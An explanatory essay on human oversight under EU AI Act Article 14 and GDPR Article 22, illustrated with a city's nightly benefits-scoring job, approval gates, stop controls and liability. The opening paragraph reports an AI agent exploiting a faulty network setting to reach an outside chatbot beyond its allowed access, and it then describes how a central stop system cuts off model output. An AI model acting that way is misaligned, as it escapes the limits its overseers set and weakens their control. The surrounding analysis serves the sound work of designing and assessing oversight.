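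A review before a stage cannot stop a job that goes wrong during that stage. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent working on a training task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to a chatbot on the internet, which it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company needed two and a half hours to stop the agent, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). An approver would probably not have predicted this, since the task was ordinary.

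OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps:

1. The monitoring software sends the job's number to the central system.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
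3. If somebody has stopped the job, that software refuses the request.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of looking them up for every request. If the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it fails closed, so the jobs get no more output. It also works on jobs without a built-in stop function, because the check happens where the model runs and not in each researcher's program.

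The city's job takes just under 28 minutes to produce 1,200 scores, or about 1.4 seconds per score. A stop that takes 35 seconds would let through about 25 more scores. One that takes two and a half hours would come long after the job had finished. The city could build a simple version of OpenAI's control by having the job ask for permission before each batch of 50 applications:

```
before each batch of 50 applications:
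    if somebody has ordered this job to stop:   stop
    else if the stop service does not answer:   stop
    else:                                       score the batch into the holding area

when the job stops early:
    keep all of tonight's scores from the case handlers
    cancel any letters that have not gone out
    record who or what stopped the job, when, and after which application
    alert the head of the benefits office
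```

A batch takes about 69 seconds, so a stop order at 02:10 would take effect by about 02:11.

The last four lines define the safe state, which Article 14 requires but does not describe. By 02:10 the job has scored about 430 applications. If the case handlers received those scores, they might deal with those applicants first and leave the other 770 waiting only because their applications came later in the file. Withholding all the scores treats all applicants alike, and the office can work through the applications in order of arrival.

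A stop control also needs better alerts. On 14 March, the on-call technician would have received an alert only if the job failed. The city could have the job compare its first 100 scores, which take a little over two minutes to produce, with the previous month's. If twice the usual share fell into the lowest band, the software could pause the job and wake the technician.

### Letters that have already gone out

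Suppose the city also lets the job email everyone in the lowest band as soon as it finishes, to warn that the city will refuse their application unless they send more documents within 14 days. One night the input file mixes up annual and monthly incomes, and by the time a case handler notices at 9 a.m., 640 people have received the email. The gate didn't block the job because it had a valid approval, and the stop control can't help because the job finished hours earlier.

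Article 14(4)(d) also covers reversing the system's output. To do that here, the city first has to find out who received an email from that run, which is easy only if it stored the job number with each email. It then has to withdraw the emails, cancel the 14-day deadline and restore the applications to their earlier status. Some recipients may already have withdrawn their application or borrowed money, so case handlers should phone those in the most urgent cases. If the email was a formal refusal, national administrative law determines how the city can revoke it.

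It would be much easier to hold the emails, like the scores, until an official releases them. A job that sends letters, makes payments or deletes records should probably have a second gate like this, because those effects are hard to undo and the person who approves the run at 18:46 cannot foresee them all.

### Whether an approval counts as oversight

Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops software of this kind, call a pause for human approval "a direct implementation" of Article 14. In their design, the software stops before a risky action, shows a responsible person what has happened so far, and waits for a decision. In their view, sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the Article but defeat its purpose.

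In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) hold almost the opposite view. They call a person in the loop a gate, meaning the process produces no output without that person, and a person on the loop a switch, meaning that person can prevent or change the default output.

They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Under this definition, a person can be an effective overseer without having to approve anything, and a person who must approve every decision but clicks "approve" without thinking is in the loop but not overseeing the system. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present.

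Individual contributors on Futurium, who do not speak for the Commission, have made similar points. Cristina Chiorsac writes that organisations often treat oversight as a control point when it is a human capability. Royce Priem argues that points (d) and (e) assume a period in which the person can still intervene, so an organisation has to design its system to provide one.

The Article's wording in the European Commission's consolidated text mostly supports this second view. Paragraph 4 requires that people "are enabled" to do the five things, which describes an ability, not a compulsory step. Paragraph 1 requires that they can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. If reviewers cannot cope with everything they are sent, they are not overseeing the system effectively. Kaptein and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that sending everything to a reviewer satisfies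 the letter of the Article.

But the text doesn't support a strict division between gates and oversight either. Paragraph 5 forbids a deployer to act on a remote biometric identification until two people have confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the Article lists it among the oversight measures. Point (d) also names the decision not to use the system, a decision the city's official makes every evening. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can be both a gate and an overseer. But they warn that this person may lack the necessary distance, and suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. The city's audit office could fill that role.

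Under Baum and Laux's distinction, the official would have a switch instead of a gate if the city's scheduler ran the job at 02:00 unless the official objected. On the night the official was off sick, the job would have run with nobody in a position to intervene. That would not meet their definition of oversight, which requires a prepared person who can act, even though a switch looks more like oversight on paper than a gate does. For a job that runs at night, a gate before the start and a switch during the run protect applicants better than either alone.

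A standing approval with input limits fits a third category, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. A person sets the limits in advance, inspects how the system behaves, and revises the limits. This counts as oversight in their sense only if that person also monitors what happens, so an official who renews the limits every month without looking at the results would not be exercising oversight.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

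The city must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 regardless of the AI Act's new dates. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of social aid clearly has legal effects. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises such decisions and protects the people concerned.

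The approval gate is almost no help with Article 22, which concerns the decision about an individual, because the official approves the run before the system has evaluated anyone. If the computer refused everyone with a score below 40, those refusals would still be solely automated, however carefully the official had read the approval request. Only a person who considers the individual application can change that, and in the city that person is the case handler.

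Baum and Laux note that people usually read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. They conclude that a good switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal human step that Article 22 seems to require. The difference is smaller in practice because the EU's data protection authorities have long held that a token human step does not count.

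The Court of Justice of the European Union also looked beyond the formal human step in its SCHUFA judgment (Case C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

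The judgment concerned a private agency and its customers, so it doesn't settle how the law treats a city that produces scores and makes the decisions itself. Applicants could still use its reasoning against the benefits office. If case handlers refuse 99% of the applicants in the lowest band, and can rarely say what they considered apart from the score, an applicant could argue that the score decided the case. The approvals log contains no evidence to rebut this, so the city would need evidence from the case files, such as the reasons for each refusal and how often case handlers depart from the score.

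### Who is responsible for the gate

If the gate has the serious fault of treating an unanswered request as an approval, who is responsible depends on how the gate came about.

If the software company built the gate into the scoring system with this setting, it has probably failed to meet Article 14, since a provider must ensure that its system satisfies the Act's requirements. If the company delivered the gate with a safe setting and the city changed that setting against the instructions, the city has breached its duty under Article 26 to follow them. If the company only told the city in the instructions to set up a gate, the company is responsible for choosing a suitable measure and describing it clearly, and the city is responsible for making it work.

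If the city added the gate on its own initiative, only the city is at fault. But the company has breached Article 14 if it delivered a system that nobody can stop safely, even if the city's technicians later build a stop control.

A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A gate that only delays the start of a job changes neither the model nor its purpose, so it is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. If the IT department disabled the company's stop button to make the system work with the gate, that could count, and the city would then have all the provider's duties.

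A harmonised standard on human oversight would mainly help the software company, which now has to argue from the general wording of Article 14 that its measures are good enough. Providers of systems like the city's assess their own conformity, without an outside body. If the company followed a published standard, its system would be presumed to conform, and an authority that disagreed would have to show where it falls short. The presumption would not extend to the city's own gate or to the city's duties under Article 26, although the standard would give the city a useful model. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European standards bodies were aiming to finish the main standards in the last quarter of 2026. The standard on human oversight, still open for comments in October, will probably be late.

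Langer and colleagues warn that, until then, small companies may avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires, while others could present almost any arrangement as compliant. After an incident, an organisation can always argue that whatever oversight it had was the best possible.

### Fines and damages

Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A software company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore pay up to 60 million euros, and a small one with a turnover of 20 million euros could pay up to 600,000 euros. The amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets a higher limit for prohibited AI practices, at 35 million euros or 7% of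 turnover.

Each member state decides how far the fines apply to public authorities, so whether the city can be fined depends on its country. A city that cannot be fined still has to correct the problem if the market surveillance authority orders it to. Authorities setting a fine consider, among other things, the technical and organisational measures the organisation had taken. A working gate might therefore reduce a fine, but a log full of two-second approvals could increase it.

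Fines do not compensate applicants. The Commission planned a directive on civil liability for AI but, as Bauer notes, withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it easier for injured people to prove that a complex product was defective. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not aid that arrives two months late. An applicant would probably have to rely on national rules on the liability of public authorities, or on the GDPR if the city had also broken data protection law.

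### What would count as proof

Most proposals for testing compliance examine procedures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks and classifies each as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness and safety are tests.

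The city's gate would do reasonably well on this list because the city has documented who is responsible for oversight and the gate's log is tamper-evident. But it would fail the manual override check, which requires that a person can take control at any time during operation. Three of the checks concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, so they are of little use for judging an official who approves a nightly run. None of the seven checks would show whether that official notices a faulty file.

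Contributors on Futurium want a detailed record of each decision. Such a record is stronger evidence than a checklist because it documents what happened on a particular night rather than a general procedure. It can show that the official had the chance to refuse, but not that the official would have recognised a reason to do so.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, doubts that regulators or customers can observe the ability to override at all. They can see that somebody was assigned and trained, but people with training still follow bad advice from AI. Bauer would accept a financial commitment as proof: the provider promises to pay if the human safeguard fails. Since the customer cannot always prove a failure, the promise has to exceed the loss:

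```
payment promised >= loss / probability of proving the failure
```

If a failure costs the city 10,000 euros and the city could prove half of all failures, the company would have to promise at least 20,000 euros for each failure the city proves. The company must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the full sum. In Bauer's model, Austrian courts would enforce only the actual loss of 10,000 euros. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised human fallback capability as an interest such a clause can protect. The payment would also go to the city and not to the applicants, whose rights Article 14 is meant to protect.

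Experiments, such as the test with planted errors, come closest to measuring what the Article requires. Langer and colleagues would measure how many errors overseers detect, whether they intervene when necessary, and whether they correct bad outputs properly. Researchers could also compare designs. For example, the city could give its officials practice requests, some showing last night's figures beside tonight's and others showing only tonight's, and see which faults they catch. The method works only where there is a right answer. Everyone can agree that an annual income in a monthly column is an error, but people define fairness in conflicting ways, so no experiment can simply count how many unfair rankings an official missed.

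The stop control is easier to test. Once or twice a year, the city could start a practice job with a faulty file at 02:00, without warning the on-call technician, and measure the time until the last score. If the alert arrives at 02:03 and the job stops at 02:09, the technician has prevented about two-thirds of the scores. If scoring continues until 02:28, the job has finished by itself, and the city cannot rely on the stop control.
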